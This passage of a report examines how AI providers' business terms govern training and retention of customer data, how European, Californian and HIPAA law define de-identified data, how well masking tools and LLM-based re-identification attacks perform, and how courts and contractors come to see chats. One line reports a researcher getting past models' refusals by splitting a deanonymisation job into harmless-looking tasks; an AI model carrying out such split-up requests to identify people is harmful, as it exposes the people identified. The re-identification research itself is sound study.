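Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index. Chavez reports that each edition analyses a million API transcripts, which Anthropic describes as mostly enterprise use. Anthropic built the index on a tool called Clio, which uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and discards groups that come from too few accounts. Analysts see descriptions of the remaining groups, not transcripts. The minimum number of accounts helps protect companies that could be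 identified by a task only they perform, even after names are removed. But a group that meets the minimum can still describe a method that several competitors each thought only they used.

### Companies between the customer and the model

Many businesses use a model through another company's software, such as a customer-service tool or a contract-management system. The software vendor is then the model provider's customer, and the provider makes its promise to the vendor. OpenAI's agreement states that no third party has any rights under it, so a business that uses the vendor's product can't enforce that promise against OpenAI and has to look at what the vendor itself promised.

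Some vendors promise much less. IPsoft's terms, effective December 2024, let it train its AI features on customers' inputs and outputs once it has "aggregated" them with other data and de-identified them so that they identify neither the customer nor any person (IPsoft, 2024). Chavez attributes a similar permission to OpenAI.

"Aggregated" has a weaker meaning here than in OpenAI's study, where Chatterji and colleagues reported totals from which nobody could reconstruct a message. Data that a vendor has combined with other data may still consist of whole messages, and a model can train on every one of them. IPsoft's conditions would require removing the parties' names from the supply contract but would not obviously require removing the prices. The legal meaning of "de-identified" is a separate matter and varies by jurisdiction.

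Data can also leave the protection of the business terms through connected apps. When a workspace user enables a third-party app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI may send relevant parts of the conversation to it. The *Service terms* treat enabling the app as an instruction to send the data, after which the app's own terms apply. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for the data unless it owns the app. Administrators can control which apps are available, so the employer's protection depends partly on whether someone has read each app's terms.

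The same login can fall under different terms depending on the service. OpenAI's business terms do not cover OpenAI Academy, a free training site, even when an employee signs in with a workspace account. If a worker pasted a real contract into an exercise there, consumer terms would apply.

### Storage without training

A company can accept all of a provider's terms on training and still object to its storage of data. OpenAI's API documentation lists training and storage separately in a table of its services. The training column reads "No" in every row, while the storage column ranges from nothing for some services to 30 days for others and "until deleted" for uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning jobs.

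Customers object to storage for reasons unrelated to training. A stored prompt can leak, an authorised employee or contractor may read it while investigating abuse, and a court may order the provider to hand it over. A law firm or hospital may also have promised its clients or patients that no outside company would keep a copy. Zero data retention addresses these objections because the provider does not keep the prompt.

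The safety argument for storing requests is that a provider can detect some misuse only by looking back over several of them. This argument is strongest for the most capable models, which can help an attacker most, and Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for them. But these are also the models companies most want to use for confidential work.

OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks while leaving stored prompts under the customer's control. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, reported its preview in August and quoted the company as saying that it does not retain prompts or responses after a request and that its staff cannot review them. This suits a bank worried about leaks. It is less reassuring when the customer is suspected of misuse, because the customer then controls the best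 evidence and OpenAI has to rely on the results of its automated checks.

#### What zero retention leaves in place

OpenAI offers zero data retention only to customers it approves, and only for eligible services. Those customers accept responsibility for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. If they upload files through the ordinary file service, the files stay on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.

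Some eligible services also keep material briefly. OpenAI may store the model's intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, to avoid recomputing a long prompt that is sent repeatedly. It also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for human review, whatever the customer's settings.

OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for a particular customer and model, with written notice in advance. It has two ways of doing so:

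- **Private retention** keeps content in encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it.
- **Safety retention** applies where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it.

These powers bring OpenAI's position closer to Anthropic's than the public argument suggests. Anthropic requires storage for everyone who uses certain models, while OpenAI reserves the right to require it for customers it selects. A company that has promised its own clients zero retention would need to plan for the possibility of receiving a notice. Neither policy changes the rule on training, since content kept for safety remains customer content.

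### One contract, five routes

Suppose the consultant wants a summary of the termination terms in the client's supply contract. The table shows what happens to the contract in each of five OpenAI accounts if nobody has changed a training setting.

| Route | Which terms apply | May OpenAI train on the contract? | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT account | Terms for individuals | Yes | In the chat history until the user deletes it |
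| Paid personal account | Terms for individuals | Yes | The same |
| Business workspace | Services Agreement | No | Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers choose the period |
| API, using free credits | Services Agreement | No | Up to 30 days by default, longer for saved conversations and files |
| API, paid | Services Agreement | No | The same, or zero retention if OpenAI approves |

Paying does not change the training terms between the first two rows or between the last two. OpenAI's terms for individuals cover personal use of ChatGPT with or without a subscription, so a consultant who upgrades to protect a client gets extra features but keeps the same training default. OpenAI's agreement for business services covers those offered "for purchase or use" and allows for promotional credits, so a developer testing with free credits also gets the no-training promise.

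Under Google's 2025 API terms, a developer outside Europe who sent the supply contract through the unpaid tier allowed Google to use it for product development. Moving to the paid tier ended that permission for later requests. Google told unpaid users not to submit confidential information. A firm could easily miss the difference between the tiers, because a prototype on the unpaid tier and the finished product on the paid tier can run the same code.

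The business and API terms also leave open whether the consultant was allowed to send the contract at all, which depends on the wording of the contract itself. OpenAI's business customers warrant that they have the rights to everything they submit, and agree to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sues over it. If the client had forbidden disclosure to outside companies, uploading the contract would breach it even under zero retention, and the consultant's firm would be liable. If the client had allowed disclosure to service providers bound by confidentiality, the workspace would probably satisfy that condition and the personal account probably would not.

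## What de-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous mean

Anthropic may keep de-identified consumer chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, and IPsoft may train on its customers' material after aggregating and de-identifying it. How much these conditions protect people depends on what "de-identified" means. Companies have a strong reason to meet one of the term's definitions. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the purpose of the process "legal rather than technical", because privacy law regulates data that identifies people.

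In an invented example, Ana Lindqvist, who holds account 48213 with a chat assistant, types: "I'm Ana Lindqvist, the only midwife on Verrin. Dr Moss diagnosed me with epilepsy on 3 March. Can I still drive to night calls?" The provider could delete the names, replace the account number with a code, count the message together with similar ones, or add random noise to that count before publishing it. The result may be de-identified under one law and personal under another. In Europe, the same data may be personal for one company and anonymous for another.

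### Identifiable, and to whom

The GDPR covers information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, directly or indirectly, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If no such means would work, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. A person can be identified without being named. For example, "the only midwife on Verrin" identifies Ana to anyone who can search the web.

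Pseudonymisation is a weaker treatment. Under the GDPR, it means processing personal data so that nobody can link them to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. The usual method is to replace an identifier, such as account number 48213, with a random code and lock away the list that matches codes to accounts. But the definition covers the whole message, so replacing the number is not enough if the text still mentions Verrin's only midwife, because a reader can identify Ana without the list.

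In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's highest court ruled on whether pseudonymised data remain personal for everyone or only for whoever holds the list. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, stepped in at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and wrote down investors' holdings. It then invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether it should compensate them. They proved their identity in one stage and answered seven questions in another, and software gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the investors' losses. Deloitte could see the codes but had no access to the database that linked them to people.

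Some participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands. The Supervisor argued that they were personal for everyone because identifying information existed somewhere. The court accepted neither position in full:

- For the SRB, which could match codes to people, the comments remained personal data.
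- For Deloitte, they might not be personal. Deloitte would have to be unable to undo the protections while it controlled the comments, and unable to identify the authors by other means, such as cross-checking.
- The SRB's duty to tell participants who would receive their data depended on what the SRB could see when it collected them. It therefore had to mention Deloitte whatever Deloitte could see.
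- If the holder passes the data to someone who may be able to identify the people, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the recipient does next.

The court set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that those rules define personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does. The European Commission has since proposed adding a similar holder-by-holder test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

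The court also ruled on when information "relates" to a person. According to its press release, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author, and a regulator need not examine the opinion's content or effects to establish this. Much of what people type into a chatbot is opinion, so providers would struggle to argue that such chats do not relate to anyone.

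Like the SRB, a provider that trains on chats starts with both the text and the accounts. If it separates them but keeps a way to match them, the chats remain personal data for the provider, and it still needs a legal basis for using them. It must also tell users at the outset which recipients, or kinds of recipient, will get the chats, even if those recipients will see only coded text. Destroying the list that matches chats to accounts removes one way of identifying Ana, but what she wrote may still identify her.

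The position of an outside contractor is less settled. Suppose a labelling firm receives coded chats and rates the answers. On the judgment alone, the firm could argue that it holds no personal data, provided the text identifies nobody. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejects that argument in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It says a company that processes data on another's behalf must judge the data from the other's perspective, because controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The labelling firm would then hold personal data even if it could not name a single user. If a university laboratory received the same chats for research it designed itself, the EDPB would instead consider whether the laboratory itself could identify anyone.

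The EDPB's reasoning about outsourcing is persuasive, but Deloitte was itself working for the SRB, and the court still considered the question from Deloitte's perspective. A contractor could cite that against the EDPB's reasoning until a court rules on the point.

### The EDPB's tests for anonymity

The EDPB's guidance on pseudonymisation dates from January 2025, eight months before the judgment. It treats data as personal if someone could attribute it to a person using additional information, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). The EDPB was still working on this guidance in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026). Its draft guidelines on anonymisation followed in July and take the judgment into account.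 Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Under the draft, data that meet three criteria are safely anonymous. "No Record Isolation" means that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. "No Linkage" concerns whether someone could match a record with other data about the same person. "No Inference" means that nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular individual that could affect them and that could not be drawn from general knowledge alone. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the holder must then check whether the failure would let anyone single out a person.

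Under the draft, if anonymisation fails for one person, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal unless it handles the parts separately. If a provider cleans a million chats but misses Ana's, the GDPR therefore applies to all of them, so the error rate of masking tools matters legally as well as technically. The EDPB is wary of the defence that nobody would want to identify these people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of gathering scattered clues. Data that are anonymous today can become personal later, so holders should check again from time to time.

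The GDPR does not define "de-identified", but the EDPB tells controllers not to use that word, or "anonymous", for data about people who are still identifiable. A provider that called chats "de-identified" in Europe when it could still trace them to accounts would go against that advice.

### California and HIPAA

California's privacy act, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Definitions*, defines "deidentified" information as information that cannot reasonably be used to "infer information about, or otherwise be linked ...". The business holding the information must take reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly commit to keeping the information deidentified and not trying to re-identify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. It may attempt re-identification only to check whether its deidentification method works. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022)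 explains that the public commitment and contract requirements took effect in 2023, replacing conditions that dealt largely with a company's internal procedures.

Europe and California give contracts different weight. California's definition of de-identified data requires a contractual ban on re-identification, so data passed on without one do not qualify. The EDPB accepts that a ban in law can make a means of identification unlikely to be used, but it does not treat a contractual ban the same way, because the parties can revise or ignore it. A European provider can therefore use such a clause only to support technical measures.

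California also defines "aggregate consumer information" and expressly excludes a collection of individual deidentified records from it. If IPsoft's "aggregated" data still consist of whole messages, they would not be aggregate information under that definition, though they might still be deidentified. Neither category counts as personal information under the act.

American health privacy law takes a more mechanical approach. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them. It would cover Ana's message if she had typed it into her clinic's app, but not normally if she used an ordinary chatbot. The law gives two ways to de-identify a record:

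- **Safe Harbor** requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The list includes names, most places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, email addresses and account numbers, and ends with any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify the patient.
- **Expert Determination** requires someone with suitable statistical experience to find, and document, that there is only a very small risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient.

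HIPAA lets the organisation keep a code for re-identifying the record, as long as it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose the key. An American hospital can therefore hold the key and still have de-identified data, whereas a European hospital in the same position has personal data after the SRB judgment. HIPAA places little restraint on recipients outside the health system. California's rule, printed in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), forbids any person or business to re-identify de-identified patient information except for listed purposes such as treatment.

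### k-anonymity and differential privacy

Computer scientists have tried to measure the protection that lawyers describe with words such as "reasonably". Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity in 1998 for tables in which each row describes one person. The publisher picks out the attributes that an outsider might already know, such as age, sex and postcode, and makes them less precise until every combination appears in at least k rows. With k = 10, a neighbour who knows these facts about Ana finds at least ten rows that could be hers.

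The weakness is that the ten rows may have something else in common. If all of them list epilepsy, the neighbour learns Ana's diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. In a similar EDPB example, a line manager sees only how many team members chose each answer in a survey. If everyone took part and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every team member is critical of it.

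Free text is also poorly suited to k-anonymity. Any phrase might be something an outsider knows, and people seldom write identical messages, so most chats have a k of 1 unless they are reworded.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the procedure that produces a result. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

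Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from an allowance δ for rare failures. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether Ana's record was in the data. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. Designers keep δ very small.

Suppose 37 users, including Ana, asked about driving with epilepsy. Publishing the exact count is not differentially private, because the probability of the result "37" is 1 with Ana's record and 0 without it, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. So the provider adds a random number x, chosen with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). To publish a figure y, the noise must equal y − 37 if Ana's record is there and y − 36 if it isn't. Their absolute values differ by at most 1, so the probability densities differ by at most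 a factor of e^ε, which meets the definition with δ = 0. At ε = 0.5, the published count is off by two on average.

The EDPB suggests a related comparison for its inference test, which is to ask whether a conclusion about a person would still follow if that person's record had been left out. If it would, the conclusion comes from knowledge of the population. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such conclusions either. A lender can learn from a protected dataset that people in certain circumstances often default, and then turn down an applicant who was never in it.

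The guarantee is for one record and weakens when several records change together. If D and D′ differ in k records (a different k from the one in k-anonymity), one can get from D to D′ by changing one record at a time. Each step can multiply the probability by e^ε, so after k steps, with δ = 0:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) in S]

If the provider treats each message as a separate record and Ana asked six times, ε = 0.5 gives a factor of e^3, or about 20. With twenty messages the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. If δ is above zero, it also grows with the number of messages. The provider can protect Ana by treating everything one user sent as a single record, though this usually requires more noise. That does not help the adhesive plant if twenty of its engineers each describe the same method from their own accounts, because the method is then in twenty records.

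### One message, four treatments

The European, Californian and HIPAA rules would rarely all govern one message, so the table applies each in turn to Ana's.

| What the provider holds or releases | EU law | California | HIPAA Safe Harbor | k-anonymity | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message with both names deleted | Personal for everyone | Not deidentified | Fails | k = 1 | No |
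| No names, island or date; a code replaces the account number, and the provider keeps the key | Personal for the provider; perhaps not for an independent recipient | Doubtful | Arguable | k = 1 | No |
| "37 users asked about driving with epilepsy" | Anonymous unless other figures expose her | Aggregate | Passes | No individual rows left | No |
| The same count with noise, ε = 0.5 | Almost certainly anonymous | Aggregate | Passes | No individual rows left | Yes |

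The second treatment leaves: "I'm the only midwife on my island. My doctor diagnosed me with epilepsy. Can I still drive to night calls?" Under Safe Harbor, a clinic could argue that nothing on the list remains, and a critic could reply that being an island's only midwife is a unique characteristic. The clinic's key would not count against it. In California, a business that can look up Ana's account will struggle to argue that no one could reasonably link the message to her, and the act has a separate term, "pseudonymize", for this kind of data. An independent European laboratory would have to consider how hard it is to list the islands with one midwife. An AI agent may be able to do that in a few minutes.

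Exact counts can reveal individuals when someone compares them. If the provider also reports that 36 of the 37 users with epilepsy live on the mainland, subtraction shows that one islander has epilepsy. In a similar EDPB example, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total and a team made up of five of them €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. California's health agency (CHHS) warns in its *Legal Framework* that aggregated data may still be identifiable. Adding noise to both figures makes the subtraction unreliable, but each further release that includes Ana's record adds to the total ε.

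Publishing an anonymous count does not change the GDPR status of the original message, which the provider still has. Producing the count is also processing that needs a legal basis, though the EDPB presumes that the basis for the earlier processing covers it when both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes.

The provider would want the second version for training, because a model cannot learn from a count how to answer a midwife who may have to stop driving. Developers can also add noise during training, which limits what the finished model reveals about any one record, but the training text is still Ana's message.

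## Can conversations be de-identified?

To delete the names, the island and the date from Ana's message, a provider first has to find them, and with millions of conversations only software can do that. The best-documented tool is Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 and that anyone can download and run. OpenAI uses a version with extra training in its own privacy work, but the published results are for the released version, so they are only a guide to how well OpenAI cleans ChatGPT conversations.

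### How the filter works

Privacy Filter labels every token in a text and generates no text. The labels cover eight kinds of identifier: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or as a complete one-token identifier. Another label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. If "Ana" and "Lindqvist" were one token each, the correct labels would be "beginning of a name" and "end of a name".

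The model calculates a probability for each label at every token. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately can produce impossible sequences, such as a name that ends without starting. OpenAI (2026) explains in the filter's model card, a technical description of the model, that a further step scores whole sequences of labels, excludes the impossible ones and keeps the one with the highest score. Software then replaces each identifier with a placeholder. If everything worked, Ana's message would read: "I'm (person), the only midwife on (address). Dr (person) diagnosed me with epilepsy on (date). Can I still drive to night calls?" Her job and her illness stay in the text because no category covers them.

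Whoever runs the filter can adjust how it scores text. Raising the score for ordinary text increases precision, the share of masked text that was identifying. Raising the score for identifiers increases recall, the share of identifying text that the filter masks, but it also masks more harmless words. A provider that wants training data has a reason to favour precision, since text full of placeholders is of little use for training, while the person who wrote the text would usually prefer recall.

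Researchers often combine the two measures into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On PII-Masking-300k, a large multilingual set of artificial texts, the filter reached 98.04% recall and 94.04% precision, which gives an F1 of 96%. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.) OpenAI found many identifiers that the dataset's makers had failed to label. Correcting for these raised F1 to 97.43% and left recall almost unchanged. These figures count tokens. When OpenAI counted complete identifiers instead, F1 before the label corrections was 92.6%.

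### Harder texts

OpenAI also tested the filter on short artificial examples, about 1,200 of each type. In one type, a hint came just before the identifier, as in "This is my home landline number:" followed by the number. In another, the hint came afterwards, and in the last there was no hint. The table gives recall for some categories.

| Identifier | Hint before | Hint after | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|
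| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The filter can usually recognize an email address by its format alone, but a phone number without context can look like an order number or a measurement. When someone pastes a column of numbers from a spreadsheet into a chatbot, the filter has little context to tell these apart.

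Recall also fell to 67% when digits in people's details were spelled out as words, and to 63% when extra spaces broke up the details. With the hint in front, recall was 96% in English but about 72% in Indonesian, Turkish and Arabic. In another test, a user said early on that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. The further apart the two messages were, the more often the filter missed the number.

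OpenAI's announcement describes the filter as "not an anonymization tool", and the model card recommends human review for sensitive work in fields such as medicine and law.

Steele (2026), in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, reported far worse results on real documents. Steele is head of AI at Tonic.ai, which sells a competing product, Textual. Tonic tested both products on more than 500 documents of the kind its customers process. The filter's recall was 10% on web pages and 38% on health records, while Textual's F1 was at least 92% on every type of document.

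The conflict of interest affects the test because Tonic chose the documents and trains Textual on similar ones. Its examples of missed identifiers include a company's email address for customer orders, which the filter may be designed to leave alone because its email category covers only personal addresses. OpenAI's own test on artificial medical and legal questions also found lower recall than on the main benchmark, but recall in that test was 79.5%.

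Steele's other experiments are more useful for judging what OpenAI might achieve internally. When Tonic changed the settings to favour recall, the filter found 14 of 15 identifiers in four sample texts, but it made five times as many predictions and labelled words such as "our" and "please" as people. Extra training worked better, and with 500 labelled documents the filter's F1 on health records reached 92%. If OpenAI trained a version on real chats, it could therefore do much better on them than the released one.

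### From identifiers to conversations

A filter with 98% recall can still leave identifiers in many conversations, because a conversation usually contains more than one. Suppose a conversation contains ten identifiers and the filter has a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so about 18% of such conversations keep at least one identifier. With twenty identifiers, the share is about 33%. With ten identifiers and 90% recall, it is about 65%.

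In practice the misses are probably not independent, because a filter that misses an unusual surname will tend to miss it each time it appears. If a filter with 98% recall missed either all ten identifiers in a conversation or none, only 2% of conversations would keep any identifiers, but those would keep all ten. The average would be 0.2 exposed identifiers per conversation, the same as with independent misses. If misses were independent, recall would have to be 99.99% to limit exposure to one conversation in a thousand.

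A first name that masking misses is harmless in most conversations, but a missed home address is not. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, one serious miss can be enough to stop a collection of chats from counting as anonymous, so a provider that relies on masking alone would struggle to meet that standard for a large collection.

### What perfect masking leaves

Even completely successful masking can also leave a person identifiable. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured whether someone could identify the person after masking, whereas most earlier tests had counted the identifiers removed. They took profiles from American census data and added invented names, phone numbers and similar details. A language model wrote medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts around each profile. Most texts mentioned one direct identifier, such as a phone number,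 and five indirect ones, such as occupation, age and marital status. Texts in a harder set only hinted at the indirect identifiers.

Twelve tools masked the texts, and another language model tried to recover the details. The attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, or indirect details that would fit fewer than about five people in the country. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Malaysian data and included Privacy Filter. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

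| How the text gives the details | US, no masking | US, average of 12 tools | Malaysian English, Privacy Filter | Bahasa Malaysia, Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 100% | 44% | 18% | 42% |
| In unusual forms | 98% | 69% | 59% | 83% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% | 18% | Too few successes without masking to compare |

Both teams chose profiles in which five indirect details were almost enough to pick out one person, so the rates would be lower for ordinary conversations. The comparison between tools is more informative. Privacy Filter did about as well as the best tools on plainly stated details in Malaysian English, but much worse on unusual forms. General-purpose language models instructed to remove personal details did better with both languages. Microsoft's Azure tool did best on the American texts, but it removed a lot of harmless material.

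For plainly stated details, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers. Krčo and colleagues also tried a method in which one model attacks a text and another rewrites it, over several rounds. The attack succeeded on 2% of the plain texts when the rewriting model had the exact list of details the attacker would look for, and on 56% when that model had a general list of identifiers. A provider that cleans real chats can't have the exact list, because any detail might identify someone.

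### Finding the person behind the text

The attacker in those experiments only had to infer details that would narrow down a population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could identify people by name. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. The researchers removed names, usernames and links from a summary of each person's posts, then had a model with web search try to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

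A larger test started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model wrote a summary of every account, and software compared the summaries and picked the 100 accounts closest to each profile. More capable models then chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%.

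Identification becomes easier as people write more. In a third test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. With 90% of matches correct, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Likewise, one question about night calls in a chat reveals little, but a year of questions about a job, a village and an illness may describe only one person.

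Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than people who want to stay hidden, so the success rates probably overstate how often an attacker would identify the average pseudonymous user. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to these users, since nothing about an ordinary profile should make a cautious attacker guess wrongly more often.

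#### Anthropic's published interviews

No provider publishes its users' chats with their identities attached, so the closest real test uses a different kind of conversation. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI model had asked professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some of the details. Three studies have tried to identify the participants:

- Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews with scientists and linked six of them to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.
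- Lermen and colleagues tried 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and believe they identified nine. Two further guesses appeared to be wrong, and the model refused or gave no answer on the other 22.
- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs, and found 43 (3.4%).

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, and a model can make the same mistake four times. If the matches are correct, most participants were safe from re-identification with 2026 tools, but scientists who described their own research were at much greater risk. The matches relied on details left in the transcripts after Anthropic redacted them for publication.

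Wen and Li then built a test with known answers. They found 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their real names, and had a model use public information to write an interview for each person, leaving out names. The five strongest attackers identified 47% to 48% of the people. Some open models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

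The researchers next took 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved and tried several defences:

| Treatment of the text | Average share identified by 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Software masks names and places | 62.0% |
| Software masks them, and a model rewords the rest | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds and removes the passages most useful to attackers | 35.1% |
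| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the sample. False details were the best defence on average, although some attackers noticed the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The more effective defences also remove or corrupt facts. If Ana's conversation were changed to make her an accountant, it would teach a model to answer a different question.

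These results come from people with an unusually large public record. Among the 822, attackers found professors easiest to identify and actors hardest, probably because a professor's work is listed publicly while actors share their credits with a large cast. Attackers may have nothing to match against for someone with no public record. The risk also grows over time as models improve. On the 143 interviews, a model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people and one from July 2026, 15 months later, identified 95%. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for five years.

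An attacker also needs the text, so a chat that stays inside a provider's systems is safer than a published interview. How much safer depends on who else can read the chat.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, under the name Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents and real prompts. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, and can sometimes see the whole conversation. Among other things, they check that the chatbot does not flatter people or pretend to be human.

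OpenAI says it hides usernames and tries to remove personal information before the reviewers see a prompt, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), this happens especially in shorter chats, which fits the filter's difficulty with identifiers that have little text around them.

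The reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A reviewer can't judge a personalised answer without knowing what ChatGPT knew about the person, but the summary gathers in one place the scattered details that made people easier to identify in the experiments. Even if the filter removed every name from Ana's question, the summary might mention that she lives on a small island and delivers babies.

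A contractor earning a reported $50 an hour or more to rate answers has little reason to look anybody up, and OpenAI can forbid it. The greater danger is probably that a reviewer recognises someone by accident, or that the text leaves the company, as it did when 404 Media's journalists saw real prompts.

404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. Constantin notes that, under the SRB judgment, hiding usernames would not remove OpenAI's duty to tell users who receives their chats. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers for users who have the training setting on.

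### Twenty million conversations in court

Courts can also order a provider to hand over chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and the federal court in Manhattan now handles the case together with similar suits by other publishers. The publishers want ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduces their work.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's deletion policy for consumer accounts and ordinary API customers, but did not cover Enterprise and Edu workspaces or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep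 the data it had already preserved.

The dispute over de-identification began when the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations relevant to the publishers' claims. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details.

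OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that a complete conversation reveals far more than a single question and answer. It added that its process removes identifiers but leaves private material that names no one, such as a reporter's work on an unpublished story. The publishers replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats itself and a protective order limited who could see them and for what purpose.

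Wang rejected OpenAI's request in December. She relied on three protections together: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and the protective order would restrict its use. She also held that conversations containing no news articles could still matter, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls because ChatGPT users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and he held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive way of getting evidence.

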